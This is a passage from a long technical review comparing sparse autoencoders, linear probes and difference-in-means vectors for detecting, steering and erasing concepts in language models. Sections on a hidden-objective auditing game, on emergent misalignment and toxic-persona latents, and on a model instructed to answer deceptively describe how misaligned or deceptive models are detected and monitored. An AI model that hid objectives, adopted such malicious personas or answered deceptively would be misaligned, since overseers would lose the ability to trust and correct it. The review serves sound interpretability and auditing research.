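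Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing the latents with the largest changes improved steering scores by 52.52% over Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's output-score filter, which did poorly in later tests. Among the latents Wang and colleagues chose, the link between interpretability and usefulness disappeared and sometimes turned slightly negative.

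Part of that drop may be statistical, since a correlation tends to shrink when researchers keep only cases that score well. The interpretability score also measures only whether a description predicts when a latent is active, not what the latent does to the output or how the network uses it. The study supports Google DeepMind's advice to measure usefulness directly instead of assuming that it follows from readable latents. It doesn't test Gao's claim, which is about understanding the mechanism, because none of the 90 autoencoders came with that understanding.

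## The case that mechanistic decomposition is left standing

Gao wants researchers to understand how networks work. Sparse autoencoders were the best-known tool for taking networks apart when they lost to linear probes. Defenders of mechanistic decomposition mostly accept the scores, but they argue that the tests suited methods that learn from labels, that decomposition is for finding concepts nobody has labelled, and that an autoencoder breaks up activations, not the computation that links them.

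### Clean labels for a known concept

When researchers have clean labels for a concept, they can train a linear probe on the full activations to find the direction that best separates the examples. A probe on an autoencoder's latents can use only the information the autoencoder kept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction holds less information than the original activation, and offer this as a reason latents do worse at detecting named concepts.

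A commenter on DeepMind's post about its negative results wrote that a model's own concept may differ slightly from the human label. The commenter imagined a latent for "schmarmful intent", with a 0.98 correlation to harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A probe on this latent would make mistakes wherever the two concepts differ, even if the latent described the model perfectly. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps the general predict what they will do, but helps less in getting them to live up to his own.

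The commenter thinks a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. DeepMind's labels can't be used for this because they don't depend on whether the model refused.

Marks makes a broader objection. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, he wouldn't expect a probe on a few of its latents to generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thinks DeepMind tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder is. He would accept a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use.

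Nanda replied that people originally hoped for three things from sparse autoencoders: finding unexpected concepts, representing concepts crisply, and decomposing activations completely. He thinks the experiment was relevant to the last two, because a crisp and complete decomposition should have done better. He would have been satisfied if the latents had performed almost as well as the dense probe, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts.

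The DeepMind team also had direct evidence that its autoencoders lost relevant information in reconstruction, whereas Marks's perfect autoencoder would lose none. His objection therefore limits what we can conclude from the experiment about decomposition in principle, but it doesn't defend existing autoencoders. Smith and colleagues concede part of his point, since they became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

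Their third reply, which doesn't depend on this experiment, is that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat good baselines. Other groups had reported failures at steering and at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few clear wins mostly came from niche settings with simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression, a pattern for searching text.

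### Tests with artificial concepts

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a linear probe must win. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish between a concept that a model encodes linearly and one that a linear probe can read. The two come apart under superposition. Suppose there are $n$ possible concepts, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Ignoring constants, the number of dimensions an activation needs for someone to recover the active concepts is about

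$$k \ln\frac{n}{k} \quad \text{with a nonlinear search}, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k} \quad \text{with a linear readout.}$$

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, this gives about 920 dimensions for the search and 20,000 for the linear readout. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 4,096 dimensions as typical for a language model's activations, which would be enough for the search but far too few for the linear readout.

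Tests of the idea used artificial data in which the true concepts and directions were known. The test data combined familiar concepts in new ways. In a simple version with three concepts, the training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. The label depends only on the first concept. A classifier can do well in training by using the second concept as a stand-in, but it then fails on the new pair.

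When given the true directions, an algorithm that searches afresh for a sparse combination of them to fit each activation classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, with up to 10,000 concepts. A classical algorithm that also had to learn the directions reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe, but did worse than the probe with more concepts. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. Keeping the autoencoder's directions but replacing its encoder with a fresh search for each activation barely helped, because many of the directions were wrong.

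These experiments support the idea behind decomposition, since a method with the correct list of features generalised better than a linear probe. They also count heavily against sparse autoencoders, which learned a bad list even though the researchers had built the data exactly as the theory assumes.

There is much less evidence from language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the classical algorithm averaged 95.8% accuracy, the linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. The test texts resembled the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in ordinary language. So nobody has shown that the advantage on new combinations carries over to real models.

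### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues attribute the mixed record to where the concept enters the task. Researchers start with the concept in detection and steering, whereas in discovery they have to find it. That concept may be a familiar one, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

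Their main example is a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025 for generating hypotheses about large collections of text. It starts with a set of texts, each paired with a number, such as how many readers clicked on a headline. The researchers turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They select the latents that best predict the number and have a language model describe what each one responds to. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks.

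This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic modelling or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to a kind of data developers use to train language models, in which people choose between two responses. Using the latents, they found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

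A flawed latent does less harm in this kind of work. Once it has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and check whether the pattern holds without using the latent. The check will give the right answer even if the latent missed half the relevant headlines. In detection or steering, the latent's errors carry over into the result. This helps explain how a tool can do badly on the benchmarks and still be useful.

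However, not all of the examples support mechanistic decomposition. The headline study used an autoencoder to learn about headlines, and it would have succeeded just as well if the latents had nothing to do with how the embedding model computes. Movva also co-wrote *Position*, so part of that paper's main evidence comes from people who developed the method. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and that autoencoders may still improve at that work.

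One respondent to DeepMind's post took a similar view of what autoencoders are good for, comparing them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. The respondent thought autoencoders could suggest hypotheses about a model but doubted that they had found the model's true concepts. It was also unclear whether they suggested better hypotheses than black-box methods, which don't require training an autoencoder. Movva's comparison partly answers the question about black-box methods for collections of text, but not for the behaviour of models.

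### The hidden-objective audit

In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which is closer to the problem of finding something unknown inside a model. The teams had no labelled examples of the behaviour, so they couldn't begin by training a probe for it. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

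This is good evidence that latents can lead people to a problem they couldn't have named beforehand. It is weaker evidence that people need latents to do so, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well. With that kind of search, an auditor can type in a question or suspicion and read the training documents closest to it without looking inside the model.

Searching the training data requires access to it, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. It also requires a query, though a vague one may be enough. An auditor using latents can instead start with those that are unusually active and read their descriptions, but needs access to the model's activations and a trained autoencoder. A harder audit would withhold the training data and compare latents with the best black-box methods.

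### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This case is useful for comparing methods because researchers knew the behaviour but not its cause, and two groups looked for the cause in the model's activations at about the same time.

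Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. This OpenAI team compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour and measured how much each latent's average activity had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most.
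3. They steered the original model with each one to see whether it became misaligned, and steered misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether they improved. This left ten latents.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm or to deliberately bad advice. The team concluded that the model had probably learned to represent such characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers made those representations more active, so the model also showed the characters' other behaviour.

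Soligo and colleagues built a difference-in-means vector from a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing its direction from many different misaligned models made them better behaved. They used the same method to find separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

Both groups therefore found directions that control the behaviour, and both had to know what the behaviour was to do so. Soligo and colleagues needed answers already sorted into aligned and misaligned, while the OpenAI team needed prompts and a grader. They differed mainly in what they learned, because the OpenAI team's latents came with example texts that suggested why the effects of narrow training had spread, whereas a difference in means comes with no explanation. The OpenAI team also says it made progress more quickly with the autoencoder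 than with simpler representation-engineering methods, though it bases this on its own experience and not on a measured comparison.

The team then searched without the prompts that bring out misbehaviour. When it ranked latents only by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three of the sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 descriptions might well have noticed them without knowing that the model had become malicious. Soligo's method can't be used without that knowledge, because there would be no sorted answers to average. This is the best evidence for the autoencoder's advantage in discovery, though the team still needed the prompts to test whether the latents caused anything.

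Later work shows how much judgement that reading takes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same general approach and collects the 200 latents with the largest increases for each training topic. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favouring latents whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery. That choice will be easy for people who already suspect malice, but an auditor with no suspicion would have to work out which of hundreds of changes mattered.

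OpenAI's own experiments also contained a black-box clue. When the team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". Someone who read only that reasoning could have reached the same hypothesis. But this works only for models that reason in writing, and the original discovery was in GPT-4o, which doesn't.

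Once researchers had the idea of a persona, they could look for it directly. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated topics and found that the differences largely shared a small set of directions.

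Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing those directions from its activations throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment. All the results come from one model.

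| Study | What the researchers started with | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) | A known misbehaviour, prompts and a grader for it, the model before and after fine-tuning, and a trained autoencoder | Ten directions, with texts that suggest what each represents |
| Soligo and colleagues | A known misbehaviour and a misaligned model's answers, sorted into aligned and misaligned | One general direction, and others for particular kinds of misalignment |
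| Nadaf | The idea that the speaker's persona matters, and contrasting instructions; no misaligned model | A few directions for recklessness, shared across four topics |

The three results fit Peng and colleagues' distinction. The autoencoder helped most when nobody knew which concept to look for, and Nadaf needed no autoencoder once the concept had a name. A safety team monitoring for toxic personas today could use either kind of direction. OpenAI found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. A difference-in-means vector might give the same early warning, but somebody first has to discover what to watch for.

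### Activations and computations

Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. By that description, the benchmarks compared labeled probes with unlabeled ones, and neither kind explains how a network gets from one activation to the next. Mechanistic decomposition is supposed to explain this by finding circuits, so its defenders can say the benchmarks never tested its main product.

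The best-known examples of circuits come from 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Peng and colleagues also count as discovery. In one experiment, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for the word "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Experiments that changed the model's activations supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme.

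Another experiment examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One latent represented an answer ending in 5, and another represented the sum of a number near 40 and a number near 50. Together they gave 95. A linear probe could presumably have detected any of these signals, but only if someone had guessed that the model would split the sum this way and built a matching dataset. The latents also had to be specific, because one that responded to animals in general could not have shown that the model had already selected "rabbit".

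Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder uses the activations at one layer to predict the output of a later one, so its latents describe a step in the computation. This difference makes the benchmark results weaker evidence against the circuit work, but transcoders also assume that a few directions from a large learned set are enough. Smith and colleagues extend their pessimism to transcoders and to crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for several layers or models. No benchmark has shown that circuits fail as latents did at detection, though a circuit built from poor latents will also be poor.

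Circuit researchers can start from a difference-in-means vector instead of latents. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds one for each misaligned model from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, then traces which parts of the network produce that direction. It doesn't treat the direction as a measure of misalignment, because the two sets of responses may also differ in content or style.

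That study uses the method that beat sparse autoencoders as the starting point for a decomposition. The same combination would suit Gao, because a vector shows where to look and a circuit could explain what the vector depends on.

### Random baselines and repeated training

Circuits and discoveries made with latents have little value unless the latents reflect the model rather than an accident of training. One check is to replace the learned directions with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions matched trained autoencoders on several measures. This casts doubt on the measures, but it doesn't show that trained latents are meaningless.

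Another check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random starting point and see whether the same latents return. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the latents that mattered most to the model returned less reliably than others, the opposite of what one would expect. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they switched each one off. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

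They traced the problem to a few extremely large values in the models' activations. These values make most of the variation lie along a single direction, which many different groups of latents can reconstruct equally well, so each training run learns a different group. The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders accounted for 99.96% of the variance overall but missed a third of the variance outside that direction.

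Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The remedy helped less for the autoencoders as a whole, since only 44–68% of all latents reappeared with it.

This fault probably doesn't explain why sparse autoencoders lost to probes. The benchmark studies relied mainly on Gemma 2, and in Delisle and Tan's tests the most important latents for two Gemma 2 models were already stable: 87% and 92% of them returned. The finding is more worrying for circuits, because researchers often use this kind of importance ranking to choose which latents to include. In an affected model, a second team could train its own autoencoder in the same way and get a circuit with different parts.

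How serious this is depends on what someone wanted from decomposition. Marks says many people hoped for "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. Latents that change between training runs are a serious problem for that plan, and he agrees that its supporters should lower their expectations. He never relied on that plan himself. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, and he is content to treat sparse autoencoders as sophisticated clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

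## Whether a direction shows what the model represents and uses

Linear probes and difference-in-means vectors explain nothing unless they also have some connection to a model's mechanisms. A probe can be a useful classifier by detecting a pattern that merely goes along with the label, but we learn something about the model from its success only if it detects a concept the model uses.

A layer can encode a property that the model doesn't use. The layer encodes the property if somebody can recover it from the activations, and the model uses it if later layers would compute something different without it. For example, a model answering a geography question may carry information about the question's length, which a probe could read even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

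### Why the best detector and the best steering vector differ

Suppose activations have two entries. Examples with some property average (2, 0), and examples without it average (0, 0). Within each group, the entries are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The difference in means points along (1, 0), but the best linear probe points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away.

The second entry looks useless because it averages 0 in both groups. However, whatever raises the first entry for reasons unrelated to the property usually raises the second too. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first therefore cancels much of the noise. For two normal groups that vary in the same way, the best weights are

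$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the group means and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the entries vary together within a group. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction when it has unlimited data of this kind. The AUROC of any direction $w$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

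where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Direction | Gap between the groups' average scores | Standard deviation within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Best linear probe, (1, −0.8) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

Both directions separate the average scores by the same amount, but the probe's scores vary less around those averages.

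Marks and Tegmark attribute the noise to a second feature whose direction isn't at right angles to the first. In our example, the property could be truth, with direction (1, 0), and the second feature could be topic, with direction (1, 1), which varies independently of truth. A one-unit change in topic then changes the difference-in-means score by 1 but the probe's score by only 0.2. Superposition would make such overlaps common.

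Haufe and colleagues warned about the same effect in brain imaging in 2014. A classifier can give a large weight to a sensor that does not detect the brain activity in question, because that sensor helps to subtract noise from another. They proposed correcting for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix. Here that turns (1, −0.8) into (0.36, 0), which points the same way as the difference in means.

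The distinction matters for steering. Adding the difference in means moves the average example without the property from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the average for examples with it. Along the probe's direction, adding about (1.22, −0.98) is enough to give the same example a typical positive score on the probe. But this moves the first entry only 61% of the way to 2 and changes the second by nearly a full standard deviation, although the groups don't differ in the second entry. If later layers read the property from the first entry, the steering will be weak, and if they read something else from the second, it will have side effects.

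The difference in means includes every feature whose average differs between the two groups in the dataset. If the true statements averaged three units higher on truth and one unit higher on topic, the difference would be (3, 1), and steering with it would change both features.

### Erasing a concept

We can also remove a direction from the activations and check what remains. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same mean. Equal means prevent a linear classifier from doing better because, for the usual loss functions, its average loss is at least as large as it would be if every example sat at its class mean. All the examples would then sit at the same point, so the classifier would give them all the same prediction.

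In the two-entry example, removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only the second entry, where the means are equal, so no linear probe can recover the property. If we remove the component along the best detector's direction, (1, −0.8), the means still differ, and a new probe reaches an AUROC of about 0.75.

Belrose and colleagues also found the smallest edit that erases a concept in this sense. For two classes, their formula reduces to

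$$x \;\to\; x - \frac{w \cdot (x - m)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in means, $m$ is the overall mean and $w$ is the best linear probe. The probe measures how much to remove, and the difference in means gives the direction to remove it in. In our example, with equally large groups, this replaces the first entry with 1 plus 0.8 times the second. Setting the first entry to 1 would also erase the property, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.36.

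EleutherAI, the research organisation that developed LEACE, has used the result to explain why difference-in-means vectors steer well. It argues that interventions along these vectors are optimal in the worst case.

The theorem is about activations and labels, and it holds for any labels, including ones that don't correspond to anything the model represents. It explains why the difference in means is the right direction to remove when erasing linear information about a label. It doesn't show that the model was using that information, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover some of it after the erasure.

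### Checks on what a probe has found

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Each activation in Pythia-410M has 1,024 entries, so a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels on 1,025 examples. Testing on new examples usually reveals this, but not when they repeat the same words. For instance, a probe for parts of speech might memorise which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to catch this. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model can't have encoded them, and a probe can succeed only by recognising the words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang compare the two accuracies:

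$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe scores highly on both the real task and a task with randomised labels, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the model represents. Alain and Bengio's comparison with an untrained network serves a similar purpose but randomises the network instead of the labels.

More complex probes raise the same worry, because they can compute a property that the layer doesn't represent. Researchers first recovered the board from the Othello-playing network with nonlinear probes, after linear probes for black and white had failed. The linear probes failed because the network encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, so the same reading means black on one turn and white on the next. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can work out the colour by combining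 that reading with whose turn it is. Nanda later found that linear probes worked when he trained them to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

Restricting probes to weighted sums is therefore a sensible precaution for someone who wants to know what a layer represents. It matters less to an engineer who wants a detector, since a detector can compute part of the answer itself instead of only reading it from the layer.

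Another problem with linear probes is that many different directions can classify equally well. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues trained a logistic regression truth probe for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 sparse-autoencoder latents with the largest weights changed almost completely between the extreme penalty settings. Because there is no single answer to which features such a probe relies on, they used another kind of truth probe for their main experiments.

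Control tasks can't catch a correlate that the model encodes. To catch one, researchers need data in which the correlate no longer predicts the property. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes were accurate on statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some other datasets. LLaMA-2 models must therefore encode something about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

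Marks and Tegmark found a subtler correlate of truth in comparisons of numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B, true statements of the form "x is larger than y" differed from false ones in one direction, while true statements with "smaller" differed from false ones in the opposite direction, so this direction can't encode truth in general. In LLaMA-2-70B, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction for both kinds of comparison. Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on new datasets, presumably because it cancels features like this one. But even the best of these probes might track whether a statement is commonly believed instead of whether it is true, because Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

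### What successful steering shows

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions affected what the model wrote. They gave it two translations of Spanish words, labelled true or false, followed by a third for it to label. They then shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along a probe's direction. The shift was just large enough to move the probe's rating from that of an average false statement to that of an average true one, or the reverse.

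An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Training data | Model | Logistic regression: false to true, true to false | Difference in means: false to true, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 13B | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Statements about cities | 70B | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
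| Likely and unlikely text | 13B | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70B | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means worked far better for steering than logistic regression, even though both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. We would expect this from the two-entry example. But the advantage was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false. The geometry explains how a good detector can steer badly, but it doesn't tell us how much the two methods will differ in a given model.

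The difference in means between likely and unlikely text often steered the model's judgement of truth well, although it classified truth poorly and came from text that wasn't factual. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. If so, the vector changed the model's answer through something other than truth. An experimenter who had seen only the steering result could easily have called it a truth vector.

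Steering can also succeed with very different vectors. Braun and colleagues used seven prompt formats to build vectors for the same behaviours from the same examples. Some formats appended the answer, for example, while others added instructions or worked examples. No format clearly steered better than the rest, yet the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 (nearly at right angles) to 0.86. If vectors this different have similar effects, we can't conclude from one vector's success that it is the direction the model uses for that behaviour.

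Their results on reliability support the same conclusion. Activations with and without the behaviour formed separate clusters along the line between the two means on the datasets where steering worked best, but overlapped on those where it worked worst. Subtracting one mean from another always gives a vector, even if the model has no single direction for the behaviour. When steering has the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the questions, that suggests the model may not have such a direction. All these tests used one model, so others may behave differently.

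A successful edit also doesn't show where a model represents a concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) revisits an earlier experiment that used linear probes to pick out 16 attention heads as the place where a model handles truthfulness. Attention heads are small components that move information between tokens. The best possible edit to those 16 heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all of it did. The paper concludes that the localisation clearly fails, even though this result looks like strong evidence for it.

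A steering vector may also change behaviours that nobody was measuring. *SteeringSafety* (2025) benchmarks five common methods on how well they steer the target behaviour and how much they change others. Large side effects suggest that a vector combines several concepts, but they could also occur because the model itself links the behaviours.

### Detecting, steering and removing

Since each test can mislead, some researchers run all three on the same direction. An early example is *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 forum post by trainee researchers whom Hendrycks mentored. They used pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting to wear a mask at a pet store and forgetting to wear one at a nursing home. They put each scenario into a template about happiness and looked for the direction of increasing pleasantness in Llama-2-7b-chat.

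They compared seven ways of choosing a direction, including logistic regression, the difference in means, random directions, and the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate". The tests were as follows:

- **Detecting:** does the direction pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair? Logistic regression did best, at about 83%, but "Love" minus "Hate" reached about 78% with no training data. Even random directions managed about 60%.
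- **Steering:** when the model continues a story, does adding the direction produce a happier continuation than subtracting it? Most methods worked in the middle layers. Logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later ones.
- **Removing:** after the direction is gone, can a new classifier still tell the scenarios apart? Removing the difference in means worked about as well as LEACE. Removing the logistic regression direction made no visible difference.

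The difference in means did well on all three tests. Apart from LEACE, the only other direction whose removal worked well was the main axis of variation among the differences between paired scenarios. The researchers suggest that logistic regression relied on spurious correlations, which help it classify but have no effect on the model's later layers. That may be right, but the two-entry example produces the same pattern without any spurious correlation. There, the probe steers badly and removing its direction leaves information behind because the probe cancels noise. The post doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

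The removal test also provides little evidence about the model. Belrose and colleagues' theorem guarantees that, apart from sampling error, any linear classifier will fail once the difference in means is removed, whatever the model does with the information. The classifier's failure therefore mainly confirms that the experiment worked. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger Llama model, but Hendrycks was involved in that work too, so the two studies aren't independent confirmations.

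To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to remove it while the model runs and see how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. Belrose and colleagues repeated their experiment on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, by erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. Their edit removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11, near the end of the network. The older method did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions, so it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of part-of-speech information in particular.

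Linear probes read parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers, but the model depended on that information most at a different layer. This illustrates the difference between encoding a concept and using it.

Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several larger models. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the information. The size of the effect is less certain, because a cruder erasing method raised the error to 3.24, presumably by destroying other useful information too. Parts of speech are also a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues say their method still needs testing on narrower ones.

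### When the probe's direction matters but its main parts do not

In a September 2026 experiment, Tiwari and colleagues applied the removal test to a truth probe. They instructed Gemma 2 to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction from the activations at layer 20 flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction affected the output.

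They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to find out which parts of the direction mattered. They ranked the latents by how closely each pointed along the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each. Only 2 of the top 16 latents and 22 of the top 200 appeared on both lists, though even this overlap was far more than expected by chance.

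| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 latents closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

Anyone who tried to explain the probe by reading the 16 latents nearest to its direction would mostly read latents with little influence on the answer. One reason is that ranking latents by direction alone ignores how active each one is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by both direction and activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The title's contrast between decodability and causality therefore applies to the individual latents and not to the probe, which passed tests of both.

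When the researchers removed the 16 shared latents and tested the model on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy under the deceptive instructions fell from 40% to 33%, so the model became no more honest. The direction therefore seems to carry evidence for answering "True", which is narrower than a concept of honesty. These results come from one layer of one model, with one autoencoder.

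In April 2026, an independent researcher tested whether refusal and sycophancy depend on such directions in a wider set of models, from four families. The directions came from both logistic regression and the difference in means. Nearly all of them detected the behaviour well, and steering with them changed it as intended. Removing them had much less consistent effects, which varied with the model and the behaviour. Sometimes only removing the difference-in-means direction weakened the behaviour, and sometimes only removing the probe's direction did. In other cases, removing either one weakened it, or neither did so reliably. In one case the behaviour became slightly more common.

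This is evidence against assuming that the difference in means is always the direction the model uses. The researcher thinks the two groups of examples also differed in other ways, such as formality or length, and that the difference in means captured those features too, so removing it deleted mostly irrelevant information. Even when removing a direction doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still use that direction, because later layers may rebuild the missing signal from other information. Two behaviours are also too few to show how common the problem is.

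### What each test supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe is accurate on new data | The layer encodes the property, or something that goes with it, in a form a weighted sum can read | Which of the two it is, and whether the model uses it |
| The probe does much worse on a control task, and stays accurate when likely correlates reverse | The probe did not just memorise words, and those correlates do not explain its accuracy | Other correlates, and whether the model uses the information |
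| Steering changes the output as intended, more than random vectors do | Later layers respond to a push in this direction | Whether the direction represents the named concept, and whether the model depends on it when nobody is steering |
| After removal, no new linear probe can recover the property | The edit erased the linearly readable information | Whether the model was using it |
| Removal changes the matching behaviour, more than removing random directions does | The model normally depends on something along this direction | What that something is, and how the model computes it |

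The harmful-intent probe that beat sparse autoencoders meets the standard in the first row and part of the second. Its near-perfect score on disguised requests supports the claim that layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B encodes harmful intent, or something very close to it. Smith and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses that information when it replies, so the result doesn't yet explain the model's behaviour. The difference-in-means vectors on AxBench also meet the standard in the third row, though they steered the model only weakly.

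A simple direction can count as a finding about how the model works, however easy it was to compute, if removing it changes the model's answers. Removing the truth probe's direction did this in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. A sparse-autoencoder latent has to pass the same tests, and a convincing description of the texts that activate it is not enough.

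## Whether access to the internals does the work

The harmful-intent probe used activations that Gemma 2 9B had computed from a prompt. If a classifier given only the prompt's text had been equally accurate, access to the activations would not have improved accuracy. Smith and colleagues didn't run that comparison, but other researchers have run parts of it on other tasks.

### Four classifiers with the same labels

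For any given task, a researcher could take one set of labelled texts and compare four classifiers:

- a linear probe on the activations of the monitored model
- a text classifier that learns from the same labels but sees only the words
- a language model that reads the text and answers a question about it, such as whether the request is harmful
- a linear probe on a different model, which reads the same text but took no part in the conversation

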